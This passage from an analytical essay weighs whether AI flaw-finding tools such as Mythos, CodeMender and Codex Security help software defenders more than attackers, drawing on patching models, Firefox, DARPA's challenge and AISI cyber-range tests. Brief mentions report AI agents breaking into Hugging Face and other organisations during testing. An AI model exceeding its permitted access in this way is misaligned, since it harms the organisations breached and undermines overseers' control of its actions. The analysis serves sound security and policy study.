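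Fixing only some of the flaws is a little more useful than the model implies. An attacker with three usable flaws is worse off than one with 300, because defenders who notice an attack can often identify the flaw and fix it. Once they have fixed all three, the attacker has to search for more. Partial patching can therefore limit how long a campaign lasts or how many targets it reaches, even when it can't prevent the first break-in.

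It also assumes that one flaw is enough. Murphy and Stone (2025) point out in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that some notable attacks needed several exploits. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on an Iranian nuclear plant, used four zero-days. If an attacker needs a flaw in each of two separate layers, and each layer has ten flaws of which the defender fixes 90%, the attacker's chance of success falls from 26% to about 7%, provided that no single flaw opens both layers.

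### When the two sides find the same flaws

The assumption of independence matters most. Suppose the attacker and the defender each find 300 of the thousand flaws. If they search independently, the defender will have fixed about 90 of the attacker's 300, leaving him 210. If they use the same AI and it finds the same 300 for both, the attacker has none left to exploit, even though 700 flaws remain in the system. So *d* should be the chance that the defender has fixed a flaw *given that the attacker can find it*.

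The overlap has to be nearly complete, though. If the defender fixes 99% of the 300 flaws an attacker finds, three remain, and the attacker needs only one. A defender using the same AI model as the attacker could still miss some, because two runs don't search in exactly the same way, and the attacker can run the model for longer or on code that the defender neglected.

An attacker whose AI is better than the defender's is a worse problem. Suppose the defender's AI finds and fixes 990 of the thousand flaws but cannot find the last ten. If the attacker's AI finds each of those ten with probability 0.3, he has a 97% chance of finding at least one, the same chance he had against the small system before anyone patched it.

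### How often people found the same flaw

Before AI tools became good at finding flaws, several researchers tried to measure how often two people found the same one. Eric Rescorla, a security engineer, approached the question indirectly in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a paper he presented in 2004. If searching depletes the supply of flaws, people should find fewer of them as a program ages. To test this, Rescorla took a US government index of published flaws and worked out when programmers had introduced 1,391 of them.

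He found little sign of depletion. Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0 showed no clear decline in discoveries over the years he studied. When he grouped flaws by the year in which they first appeared, only those from 1999 showed a significant decline. When he pooled all the data, in a way that he knew exaggerated depletion, he estimated that half the flaws would be found in roughly three years. He couldn't rule out that there was no depletion. Serious flaws didn't run out any faster than minor ones.

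Rescorla had no measure of how hard people were searching. If the supply of flaws halves while the number of people searching doubles, they will find about as many as before, and his method would show no progress. Geer also mentions a study that found a falling rate of discovery in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers take unusual care over security. Rescorla's result is a good reason to doubt that ordinary patching had exhausted the supply by 2003, but it doesn't show that exhaustion is impossible.

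He drew a surprising conclusion from it. Publishing a flaw along with its patch tells attackers where to strike, and they can then attack everyone who hasn't installed the patch. Call the cost of those attacks *C*<sub>pub</sub>. If the finder stays silent, there is no cost unless an attacker finds the flaw too, with probability *p*. In that case the attackers first use it secretly, at a cost of *C*<sub>priv</sub>, and the public attacks follow anyway. Publishing reduces the expected damage only if:

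*p*(*C*<sub>priv</sub> + *C*<sub>pub</sub>) > *C*<sub>pub</sub>

If the secret and public attacks do equal harm, *p* has to be above 50%. If *p* is only 20%, the secret attacks have to do more than four times as much harm as the public ones. Rescorla thought that *p* was usually tiny, so he doubted that the routine hunt for flaws was worthwhile, though he thought research on finding flaws automatically might well be.

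Later studies measured rediscovery more directly. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND examined more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had collected. The exploits and the flaws behind them stayed out of public view for 6.9 years on average. In a typical year, outsiders discovered about 5.7% of the flaws in a stockpile. Geer and Callas (2017), in *To Burn or Not to Burn*, quote RAND's conclusion that a serious attacker can always get an affordable zero-day for almost any target.

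Schneier's *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017) introduced a study he wrote with Trey Herr and Christopher Morris, which found a higher rate than RAND's. Of the more than 4,300 flaws in their records, 15% to 20% were discovered independently at least twice within a year. Those flaws were in products such as web browsers and Android, where many people look in the same places. RAND's exploits came from skilled people who kept their discoveries secret, so its figure is probably a better guide to the exploits a government's hackers hold.

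A rediscovery rate is close to the *d* that matters in the patching model, because it is the chance that defenders learn of a flaw that an attacker already has. An attacker with ten zero-days would expect to still have more than nine of them a year later at RAND's rate, and about eight at the higher rate. Both rates are far below the 90% that made a difference in the small system and the 99.9% that the large one needed.

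AI should raise these rates. If defenders can search far more thoroughly, they will find a larger share of all flaws, including those that attackers hold. Different searchers may also find more of the same flaws. Rescorla assumed that human researchers find mostly different flaws because they examine different parts of a program, but people who run the same few AI models over a whole program may get similar results. If so, Rescorla's condition would be much easier to meet, and publishing patches would make more sense than it did in 2004.

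But an attacker with AI may no longer need a flaw to last for years. Murphy and Stone cite RAND's finding that turning a flaw into an exploit took about three weeks on average. An attacker who can do this in an hour and strike the same day can use a flaw that defenders will fix next week. Rates measured in years could then greatly overstate the protection.

Geer's frog method can measure the overlap between AI tools. Running models from two developers on the same program and comparing the flaws they find would show how much their findings overlap and roughly how many more flaws they could find. The estimate would still leave out flaws that neither model could find.

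### What happens when both sides search harder

If AI makes flaw-hunting cheaper for everyone, who benefits? Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, give a mathematical answer. Their attacker wants zero-days. Their defender is everybody with an interest in patching, taken together. Both spend effort on finding flaws, measured so that one unit finds one flaw on average. If the system has *N* flaws, the attacker spends *A* and the defender spends *D*, then the expected number of zero-days is:

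min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) ÷ *N*

The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds, which can't be more than *N*. The rest is the share that the defender has missed. With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, it works out like this:

| Effort by each side | Zero-days the attacker can expect |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 |

At first, more effort on both sides helps the attacker, because they mostly find different flaws. Beyond the halfway point they increasingly find the same ones, and a flaw that both sides find is no use to the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this "OD-scaling", for offensive-then-defensive. The pattern still holds if the attacker outspends the defender two to one. The attacker can then expect as many as five zero-days at the worst point for the defender, but none once the defender has found all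 ten flaws.

They compare this to a border wall. An attacker can walk around a wall that covers half the border, so a complete wall is worth much more than twice as much as half a wall. They also identify a case that may never favour the defender. Defensive missiles sometimes miss, so when both sides fire more missiles, more of the attacker's get through. A ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of missiles, but a defender can in principle find every flaw in a program, and the whole result depends on this possibility.

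The model makes three simplifying assumptions:

1. The flaws that one side finds have no connection to the flaws that the other side finds.
2. Programmers add no new flaws during the period.
3. Each unit of effort finds as many flaws as the last, until none remain.

Garfinkel and Dafoe tested changes to each of these. They report that the basic pattern holds if discoveries overlap or if flaws get harder to find, and that more overlap favours the defender. They thought the discoveries of highly optimised search tools might overlap more than people's do, so automation could help defenders even at the start. But automation would also increase effort on both sides, which helps attackers at first, so they called its short-term effect ambiguous.

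The mathematics is convincing, but we can't use it to work out how far along the curve any real program is. With a thousand flaws and equal effort, the attacker can expect to have 250 zero-days when each side has found 500 flaws, 90 when each has found 900, and about ten when each has found 990. The point at which the attacker runs out could therefore be a long way off. The last flaws will probably cost far more to find than the first, in which case defenders may run out of money before they get there.

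The model also treats a flaw as fixed as soon as the defender finds it, which was far from true in May 2026. Anthropic runs a programme that gives selected defenders early access to a powerful AI model. Its progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), estimates that the company had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software. They had patched 75. Many of the reports were recent, but Anthropic says that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Murphy and Stone add that many firms invest very little in defence, so more effort by attackers simply hurts them.

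### The test on Firefox

Firefox is one of the best places to look for evidence that defenders can exhaust a program's flaws, because it is large, old and complicated, and skilled people have searched it for two decades. In early 2026, its maker, Mozilla, searched it again with AI models from Anthropic. Mozilla's post *The zero-days are numbered* (21 April 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security flaws in Firefox 148, and that an early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, then led to fixes for 271 in Firefox 150.

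In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), Schneier called 271 "an extraordinary number". It suggests that Firefox had many more flaws that a searcher as good as Mythos could find than years of human work had revealed. Not all of them were separate ways to take over a computer, because some were in protections that matter only after another attack has succeeded.

The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* quotes Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, as saying that the defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all". Mozilla had seen no flaw that a top human researcher couldn't have found. The blogger Nick R.J. also quotes Holley as saying that the team had found no category or complexity of flaw that people could find and Mythos couldn't.

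His reasoning resembles Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. When people can find flaws that machines can't, a patient attacker has an advantage, because he can spend months of skilled labour finding one flaw, while the defender would have to pay for that labour across the whole program. If a machine can find every flaw a person can, the defender can search the whole program cheaply, and the attacker's months of work no longer give him an advantage.

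This is a strong argument about human attackers. An attacker who could have found some of those 271 flaws in March, by hand or with a similar AI, can no longer use them on anyone who has updated Firefox. It is a much weaker argument that the flaws are running out, because Mozilla compares against flaws that people can find, and a future AI might find others. Two months earlier, someone looking only at Opus 4.6's results could have wrongly concluded that Firefox had a few dozen flaws left.

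With a first catch of 22 flaws and a second of 271, Geer's removal method gives a negative total, which is impossible. The method requires the same searcher to make the same effort each time, but the second search used a far better model, and the two searches may also have differed in code coverage and computing time. If both covered the same code, Opus 4.6 found at most 22 of 293 flaws, or less than 8%. A defender whose AI is one generation behind the attacker's could likewise miss most of the flaws the attacker finds.

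Later releases could provide stronger evidence than the April result. If Mythos searched Firefox again with the same effort and found only a handful of flaws in the old code, Mozilla would have good evidence that it had removed nearly all the flaws that attackers at that level could find. A stronger model should then search the same code. If it also found only a few, flaws in Firefox would look sparse in Geer's sense. If it found hundreds more, defenders would have to find and fix flaws again with each new generation of AI, preferably before attackers got access to it.

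Firefox doesn't seem to be unusual. Human searches had also missed many flaws in other code that many people had reason to check. According to Anthropic's report, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large part of the web, used Mythos to find 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Mythos also found a way to forge security certificates in wolfSSL, a cryptography library with a good reputation that runs on billions of devices. In May 2026, researchers disclosed a flaw in nginx, a popular web server, that had been there since 2008.

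### New flaws from new code

Even a search that found every flaw would cover only the code that existed at the time, and programmers keep writing more. In *Curves of Error*, Geer (2019) roughly calculates that 100 billion new lines of code a year, at 40 flaws per thousand lines, would contain 4 billion new flaws. Most would be ordinary bugs that are no use to an attacker, but if even one in a hundred affected security, that would be 40 million a year. Murphy and Stone note that patches can introduce flaws too.

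If each release of a program adds new flaws, its long-run security depends on how many flaws programmers add and how quickly defenders remove them, not on the size of the original backlog. Suppose each release adds 20 flaws, and defenders remove a fixed share of all the flaws present before the next release. If they remove half, the number left settles at 20, whether the program started with a hundred or a million. If they remove 90%, it settles at about two. An attacker who finds each remaining flaw with probability 0.3 then has a roughly even chance of finding at least one.

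AI is likely to increase the amount of code. If the program gains 200 flaws per release instead of 20 and the defender still removes 90%, about 22 remain, and the attacker is almost certain to find one. To get back to about two, the defender has to remove 99%. To keep the number of remaining flaws from rising, an AI that writes ten times as much code would have to make a tenth as many mistakes per line, or the defender would have to find a larger share of them.

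AI could either reduce or increase the number of flaws in new software. A developer can have an AI check each change before releasing it, so that users never run the flawed version. Murphy and Stone describe how Google used AI to find a flaw in SQLite, a very widely used database program, that human reviewers had missed. The developers fixed it before release. This is better than patching, since nobody has to install a fix and attackers get no hint of where the flaw was. Checking works less well if the AI that does it tends to miss the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the code. A mistake that a popular model makes habitually could also appear in thousands of programs, and an attacker who learned to recognise it could exploit it in all of them.

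Geer anticipated this problem in 2014. Colleagues had told him of web applications so large that only a machine could have written them, and he said that machine-made flaws might change his view that flaws were scarce, though he couldn't yet say in which direction. Mozilla's optimism has a similar condition. It expects the flaws in a program to be finite and understandable as long as people can still understand the code, but AI-assisted development could produce code they can't understand.

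Garfinkel and Dafoe thought the situation would "decisively favor defense" if tools found a large majority of flaws faster than programmers added new ones. A browser maker with good AI, a large security team and automatic updates might reach that point, at least against attackers whose AI is no better than its own. The easiest program to clear of flaws would be one that its owners still maintain but seldom change. Nobody fixes the existing flaws in abandoned software, even though no new ones are being added.

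## Does AI help defenders more than attackers?

After defenders find a flaw, it remains open to attack while they confirm it is real, judge how serious it is, and write, test and release a patch. An attacker who finds the same flaw has to turn it into an exploit and use it. AI speeds up both jobs, so whether it helps defenders more depends largely on which side still has slow steps that AI can't do.

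### From discovery to a published patch

Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) follows a flaw in the Chrome browser through each of these stages. Chrome's security team has long looked for flaws by fuzzing, which means automatically feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs and watching for crashes. In early 2026 the team also built a system in which Google's Gemini model reads Chrome's code and reasons about it to find flaws. A second AI checks the findings against developers' notes on which parts of the program should trust each other. Models give different answers on different runs, so the team searches the same code several times. One flaw found this way had been in Chrome for more than 13 years and would have let an attacker escape the browser's sandbox and read files on the computer. Google still uses fuzzing, which it finds especially good at catching flaws that involve distant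 parts of the program.

The next step is triage, which means separating real flaws from mistakes and duplicates. This used to take a person between five minutes and more than half an hour per report. By March 2026, Chrome had already received more reports that year than in all of 2025. An automated system now discards spam and duplicates, reruns each demonstration of a flaw on the affected versions, estimates the severity and assigns the flaw to a developer. Google estimates that this saves developers hundreds of hours a month.

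One AI agent proposes several versions of the patch and another criticises them. Other agents write tests, and a developer reviews the result. Chrome 149 and 150 together contained 1,072 security fixes, more than the previous 23 releases combined. Google says fixes take one to two days from triage to release, although less urgent ones may wait weeks for the next major version. AI also checks new code before it enters the browser, and in May 2026 these checks blocked more than 20 flaws.

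Most open-source software has nothing like the large staff Google pays to maintain Chrome. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, which found that in 94% of the widely used open-source projects it studied, fewer than ten developers wrote more than 90% of the code added in a year. Many of these developers are volunteers, and AI that finds flaws adds to their work before it helps them.

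Attackers can tolerate more mistakes from AI than defenders can. If an AI writes ten exploits and only one works, the attacker can use that one. If it writes ten patches and one breaks the program, releasing that patch harms every user who installs it, so a person has to check all ten. Defenders have advantages too. Chrome's developers, for example, know how they meant the program to work and can search new code for flaws before anyone else sees it, and a single patch protects everyone who installs it.

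### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The largest public test of AI as a defender was the AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, before most of the current tools existed. DARPA, the American military's research agency, held it to test whether AI systems could find and patch flaws without human help. Seven of 42 teams reached the final, in August 2025. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that each finalist's system ran by itself for about 143 hours, with $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of credit for AI models.

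The organisers planted flaws in copies of real open-source programs, such as the download tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark. They wrote most of these flaws by hand, basing them loosely on old ones, so that an AI couldn't recall the answer from its training. Some tasks covered a whole program and others only a recent change to it. A patch earned up to six points and an input that demonstrated a flaw earned up to two, with less for late submissions and a penalty for inaccurate ones. The organisers tested each patch against the flaw-demonstrating inputs from every team.

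In the final, the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA first gave the total as 70, then corrected it, so older accounts have lower percentages. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and produced patches for 11 of them. A patch took 45 minutes on average. At the semifinal a year earlier, the teams had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. Some of the improvement may come from a rule change, since teams in the semifinal could only submit patches for flaws they had demonstrated themselves.

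According to *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, by Trail of Bits, the security firm that came second, DARPA's figure of about $152 per task covers any successful submission, including a demonstration of a flaw or a correct verdict on somebody else's bug report, so it is not the price of a patch. The seven teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 flaws they patched. A single system would have cost less, because the teams repeated much of one another's work. Even $8,300 is cheap for a serious flaw, since companies sometimes pay outside researchers hundreds of thousands of dollars to report one.

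The tasks were not especially hard. Zhang and colleagues later tried standard tools on them, in easier conditions than the teams had faced. An ordinary fuzzer found 34 of the 63 flaws. Claude Code, a general programming tool, patched 33 when given demonstrations of the flaws, even though its model was already several months old at the time of the final. Team Atlanta won with nearly 80% more points than the runner-up, largely because its system kept running while others broke down. One rival's system produced more than 1,200 demonstrations of the same flaw and then crashed. Zhang and colleagues think a system that only applied the basic techniques, but did so reliably, would have finished in the top three.

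AI models have improved a great deal since then, so the final is a poor guide to how many flaws they can find today. Its lesson about checking patches is probably more lasting. A patch can compile, stop the demonstration from working and pass all the program's tests, yet still be wrong. To rule this out in their own experiment, Zhang and colleagues had two reviewers read the patches independently. Generating the patches with AI cost $341, and reviewing them took two person-weeks.

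The teams later used their systems to search real software for flaws, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that they had found 83 by March 2026. A month later, Anthropic announced a project that had found thousands of flaws.

### Project Glasswing

In early April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to release to the public. It called the arrangement Project Glasswing. Most of the figures come from Anthropic, which sells access to its models and so gains when people believe they are powerful.

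In its update of 22 May, Anthropic reported that the partners had used Mythos to find more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Mozilla's 271 fixes to Firefox came from the same model. Anthropic had also used it to search more than 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos flagged 23,019 suspected flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Anthropic and six outside security firms checked 1,752 of these. They confirmed that 1,587 (about 91%) were real, but rated only 1,094 (about 62%) high or critical. If the rest of the 6,202 are similar, the search found nearly 3,900 serious flaws.

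The numbers drop steeply after that. Anthropic had reported roughly 530 serious flaws, and maintainers had patched 75 of them. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a security mailing list (Coopersmith, 2026), gives the same day's totals for flaws of every severity as 1,596 reported and 97 patched. Maintainers had therefore patched about 14% of the reported serious flaws and 2% of the rest, which suggests that they were fixing the worst ones first.

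The newest totals, from 2 November, come from the dashboard of Anthropic (2026). They cover all its Claude models and all severities:

| Stage | 22 May, rated high or critical | 22 May, all severities | 2 November, all severities |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI suspects a flaw | 6,202 | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| People have checked it | 1,752 | | 6,376 |
| They confirm that it is real | 1,587 | | 6,009 |
| Maintainers have received a report | 530 | 1,596 | 5,087 |
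| Maintainers have patched it | 75 | 97 | 629 |

A flaw doesn't have to pass through every row, because Anthropic sends some maintainers unchecked reports at their request.

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches:

1. It was too early. Security researchers normally give maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish the details, and most of that time was still to come.
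2. Anthropic was probably missing some patches, because maintainers don't always announce that a fix concerns security.
3. Maintainers were overloaded. A serious flaw took them two weeks to patch on average.

We can check the first reason against the November totals, because by then the 90 days had run out for every flaw that Anthropic had reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those 1,596 flaws, about 60% of them would still have had no patch after more than five months. The true share could be lower, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that many of its reports later proved to be duplicates and were removed from the November totals. Undercounting may also account for part of the gap. But overload looks like the main reason, because maintainers had replied to 3,635 of the 5,087 reports, and so had evidently seen most of them, but had patched only 629.

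Between May and November, maintainers patched about three flaws a day. At that rate they would need nearly four years to clear their existing reports, and Anthropic's models were flagging about 90 more suspected flaws a day. This estimate is rough because some reported flaws will never need a patch. Companies that fix their own code work much faster. Anthropic reports that customers used one of its public models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

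In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity (2026) of VulnCheck, a firm that sells data on software flaws, compared Anthropic's totals with its public record of individual findings. Anthropic reported 421 patched flaws in its summary, but the record contained only 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity also notes that curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received five findings from Mythos: three were false, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real security flaw. Five findings are too few to contradict the 94% that Anthropic's outside firms confirmed, but that percentage also includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers see no need to fix.

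Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found "something fishy" in the data and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details. He also rejects the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. Anthropic has since answered part of this criticism by publishing the details of a finding after the maintainer's deadline. Before then, it posts a cryptographic fingerprint so that outsiders can later check that nobody altered the record.

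The criticisms lower the estimate of how many dangerous flaws Mythos found, perhaps by half, which would still leave thousands. They don't reduce maintainers' work, because maintainers have to read a report before they can tell whether it is exaggerated.

### Google's and OpenAI's programmes

Google and OpenAI also use AI to find flaws, but they emphasize supplying patches more. Google's main tool is CodeMender, which had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects when Popa and Flynn (2025) introduced it in October 2025. According to a sales announcement, *Now in preview* (Gerstenhaber and Viernickel, 2026), CodeMender scans a program for flaws and builds an exploit in a sealed-off copy to prove that a flaw is real. It then writes a patch, and a second AI judges whether the patch would break anything. A developer has to approve the change.

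Any Google Cloud customer can run CodeMender with Google's public models. Google reserves its specialised model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, for governments and approved organisations in its Fairwind Program. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) reports more than 650 partners. Partners must give access only to their own security staff and protect the accounts with more than a password.

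Codex Security, part of OpenAI's Daybreak programme, scans companies' code. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that people had marked more than 70,000 of its findings as fixed. The company also reports over 500,000 that software automatically marked as fixed, but the smaller number is more reliable. Another part of Daybreak, Patch the Planet, is for open-source projects. OpenAI pays security experts to validate the AI's findings, remove duplicates and test patches before any maintainer sees them. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that projects accepted 37 changes in the first week, though some added tests or features instead of fixing flaws. By early October, OpenAI's *Daybreak* page listed 858 issues in 41 projects, 263 patches, and 143 patches that maintainers had accepted.

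| Company | Who can use its restricted model | Results it reports | Who writes the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 200 organisations, by June 2026 | 629 patches for 5,087 reported open-source flaws | Mostly the maintainers |
| Google | More than 650 partners, by September 2026 | 1,072 fixes in two releases of Chrome | AI, with a developer's approval |
| OpenAI | Vetted defenders and security firms | 143 accepted patches for 858 open-source issues | AI and hired experts, with the maintainer's approval |

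These results aren't a fair comparison, because Google was repairing its own browser and OpenAI counts issues that nobody had yet validated. Still, maintainers accepted more than half of the patches that OpenAI's teams produced, and a tested patch leaves them much less work than a report alone. The method requires paid experts, so it grows only as fast as the funding for them. OpenAI has put $17 million into open-source security and has offered another $1 billion in subsidised use of its tools to hospitals, local governments, operators of critical infrastructure, community banks and other defenders that couldn't otherwise afford them.

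All these figures count repairs. The number of attacks those repairs prevented would be a much better test of whether defenders are gaining.

### How well AI can attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures their attack skill on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model tries to take over. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company's network. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control of the network, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*.

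A month later, a newer version of Mythos took over the whole company network in six of ten attempts, according to AISI's post as quoted by Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could be luck. The newer version also completed "Cooling Tower" in three of ten attempts, which is harder to dismiss. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* explains that this range simulates an industrial control system and that no model had ever passed it. In its best attempt, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber also took over the whole company network.

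The ranges are easier to attack than many real networks. AISI points out that they have no active defenders or defensive software, and that models aren't penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore said it could not tell whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended network. It is now building ranges with defenders. The existing results still apply to networks that nobody is watching closely, like those of the organisations that Claude models accidentally broke into in 2026.

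AI can both attack networks and monitor them. Anthropic says Mythos helped a bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls, but this is a single anecdote from the company that sells the model. We have good measurements of AI attack and hardly any of AI defence, and that will remain so until AISI or somebody else runs AI attackers against AI defenders on the same network.

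### The head start

Glasswing, Fairwind and Daybreak each let defenders use a company's powerful model before attackers can, so that defenders have time to find and fix the vulnerabilities it would help attackers exploit. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its spread to nearly everyone an "adaptation buffer". She argues that society should use this time to prepare, since it can't expect to keep the capability scarce for good. Flynn likewise describes early access to Google's models as an "adaptation window".

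The head start ends when attackers can get an equally good model. They might steal the original or get around the safeguards on a public model. They can also wait for an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run on their own computers and strip of its safeguards. AISI estimated in July 2026 that two leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best models on cyber tasks. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other AI companies would have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months and might release them without adequate safeguards.

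Here is how those periods compare with the time that patching takes:

| Period | Length |
|---|---|
| Chrome flaw, from triage to release | 1 to 2 days |
| Average time to patch a serious open-source flaw that Mythos found | 2 weeks |
| Usual time before a researcher publishes a flaw | 90 days |
| Lag of two leading Chinese open-weight models on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Anthropic's forecast of when many rivals would match Mythos | 6 to 12 months |
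| Time for open-source maintainers to patch what Anthropic had reported by November, at their recent rate | Nearly 4 years |

The head start is long enough to fix a single flaw but far too short to fix them all. Even the slower maintainers could fix one in four months if they gave it priority. (The two-week average presumably leaves out flaws that nobody has fixed yet, so the typical wait is longer.) If open-weight models trail Mythos by the same four to seven months, attackers would catch up between early August and early November 2026. By 2 November, outside firms had checked about a sixth of the suspected flaws found with Anthropic's models, and maintainers had patched fewer than one in fifty.

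Who gains more therefore depends on the defender. A company such as Google, with its own code, its own AI and staff to approve patches, probably gains more from AI than its attackers do, as long as the attackers' AI is no better. A small open-source project gains much less, and so do the users of its software. The head start also has to work each time a stronger model arrives, and maintainers may receive a second batch of reports before they have finished the first.

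More people and money would help. In June, Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations, including companies in power, water and healthcare, and said it would shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would need the best tools, far more than all three companies' programmes have reached.

### How a patch helps attackers

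Publishing a patch can end defenders' head start early on the flaw it fixes. Attackers compare the old code with the new and work out how to attack anyone who hasn't updated, so they don't need an AI good enough to find the flaw on its own. Chrome's code is public, so attackers can sometimes read a fix weeks before most users receive it. Google calls this delay the "patch gap" and is trying to shorten it by testing two security releases a week instead of one.

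AI makes the gap more dangerous because it is getting better at turning known flaws into working exploits. On ExploitGym, the test OpenAI's agents were taking when they broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI's general model GPT-5.5 succeeded in about 26% of cases, and the specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber succeeded in 39.5%. An attacker with a similar model could feed it each week's patches and keep whichever exploits worked.

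AI therefore has opposing effects on Rescorla's inequality. Attackers can exploit a flaw sooner after its patch is published, but they are also more likely to find an unpublished flaw themselves, which strengthens the case for publishing. If the second effect is larger, as it may well be once attackers have models like Mythos, defenders should publish patches and concentrate on getting them installed faster. While few attackers have such a model, the case for withholding the details until most users have the fix is stronger.

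### Does defensive AI also build offensive AI?

To defend a program, an AI has to understand how to attack it. CodeMender builds an exploit to prove a flaw is real, and the teams in DARPA's competition earned points for inputs that made programs crash. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model made for defenders, spent two hours on Google's own systems and found flaws that would let an outsider run code there. It then wrote an exploit that worked every time and got past two standard protections, which an attacker could have used for a serious breach.

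Critics can reasonably object that programmes like these create the danger they are meant to guard against. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a panel of experts, left open whether attackers or defenders would benefit more from AI. It also said that both use the same cyber skills, which makes it difficult to hold attackers back without hindering defenders. The report came out in February, before Mythos, but nothing since has settled the question.

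One reply is that the skill would have appeared anyway, because a model that is good at reading and writing code will also be good at finding mistakes in it. A company that declined to build security tools would still end up with a model capable of hacking. This argument is convincing for general models but less so for specialised ones, because OpenAI's extra work on GPT-5.5-Cyber raised its score at writing exploits by half.

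Companies also reply that they control who uses the models. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes checks on partners' identities, agreed limits on what they may test, and logs of what they do. The partners use the model on behalf of their customers, who never get direct access. These controls should stop most criminals, but they would be very hard to enforce across hundreds of thousands of organisations, and limiting access to a few hundred leaves out nearly everyone who needs help. In June, Anthropic conceded that, as far as it knew, no company had safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release of such a model.

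A more promising reply is to favour the uses that help defenders most. AI can check new code before release, or rewrite old programs in languages that prevent common mistakes. Neither gives an attacker a list of flaws in software that people are already running. Hendrycks and Mazeika gave similar advice in 2022, warning researchers against building tools that attackers could easily repurpose. But defenders may still need to show how a flaw can be exploited to check that they have fixed it. Three teams in DARPA's final let their systems write patches without first demonstrating the flaw, but they limited how many of these they submitted and often held them back, because it was much harder to tell whether they fixed anything.

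Much of the disagreement is about how soon attackers would get these skills if the leading AI companies held back. Open-weight models lag behind those companies' models by four to seven months, which suggests that attackers would get the skills soon anyway and that holding back would mostly hurt defenders. But open-weight developers learn from the leading companies, so they might fall further behind if those companies slowed down, though nobody has measured by how much.

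Defenders' head start is also less useful against misalignment than against misuse. It exists because criminals get a new model months after its developer does. A misaligned model has its abilities as soon as it is trained, before any outside defender can use it. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face in July was still unreleased.

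## Do the fixes reach the systems that matter most?

Chrome updates itself, so most users get a fix without doing anything. Much of the software in a hospital or water utility doesn't, so staff have to find the affected machines, get the patch, test it, stop the equipment and install it.

### From a published patch to an installed one

Suppose a company publishes a patch for its remote-access gateway, which a large cloud firm, a hospital and a water utility all use.

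The cloud firm, the hospital and the utility each have to find out where the affected software runs. The cloud firm keeps an automatic register of its machines and can find out in minutes. Departments at the hospital buy their own devices, so the central list is incomplete. The utility may have forgotten that a contractor fitted a gateway at a remote pumping station six years ago.

Equifax, one of the largest American credit-reporting companies, failed at this step in 2017. According to Murphy and Stone, its staff learned of a serious flaw in Apache Struts, a tool for building web applications, and patched the systems they knew about within days, but missed one old application. Attackers got in through it two months later, went unnoticed for 76 days and took records on about 148 million Americans. Auditors had told Equifax years earlier to keep an accurate inventory and automate its patching,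 but the company had not acted on the advice.

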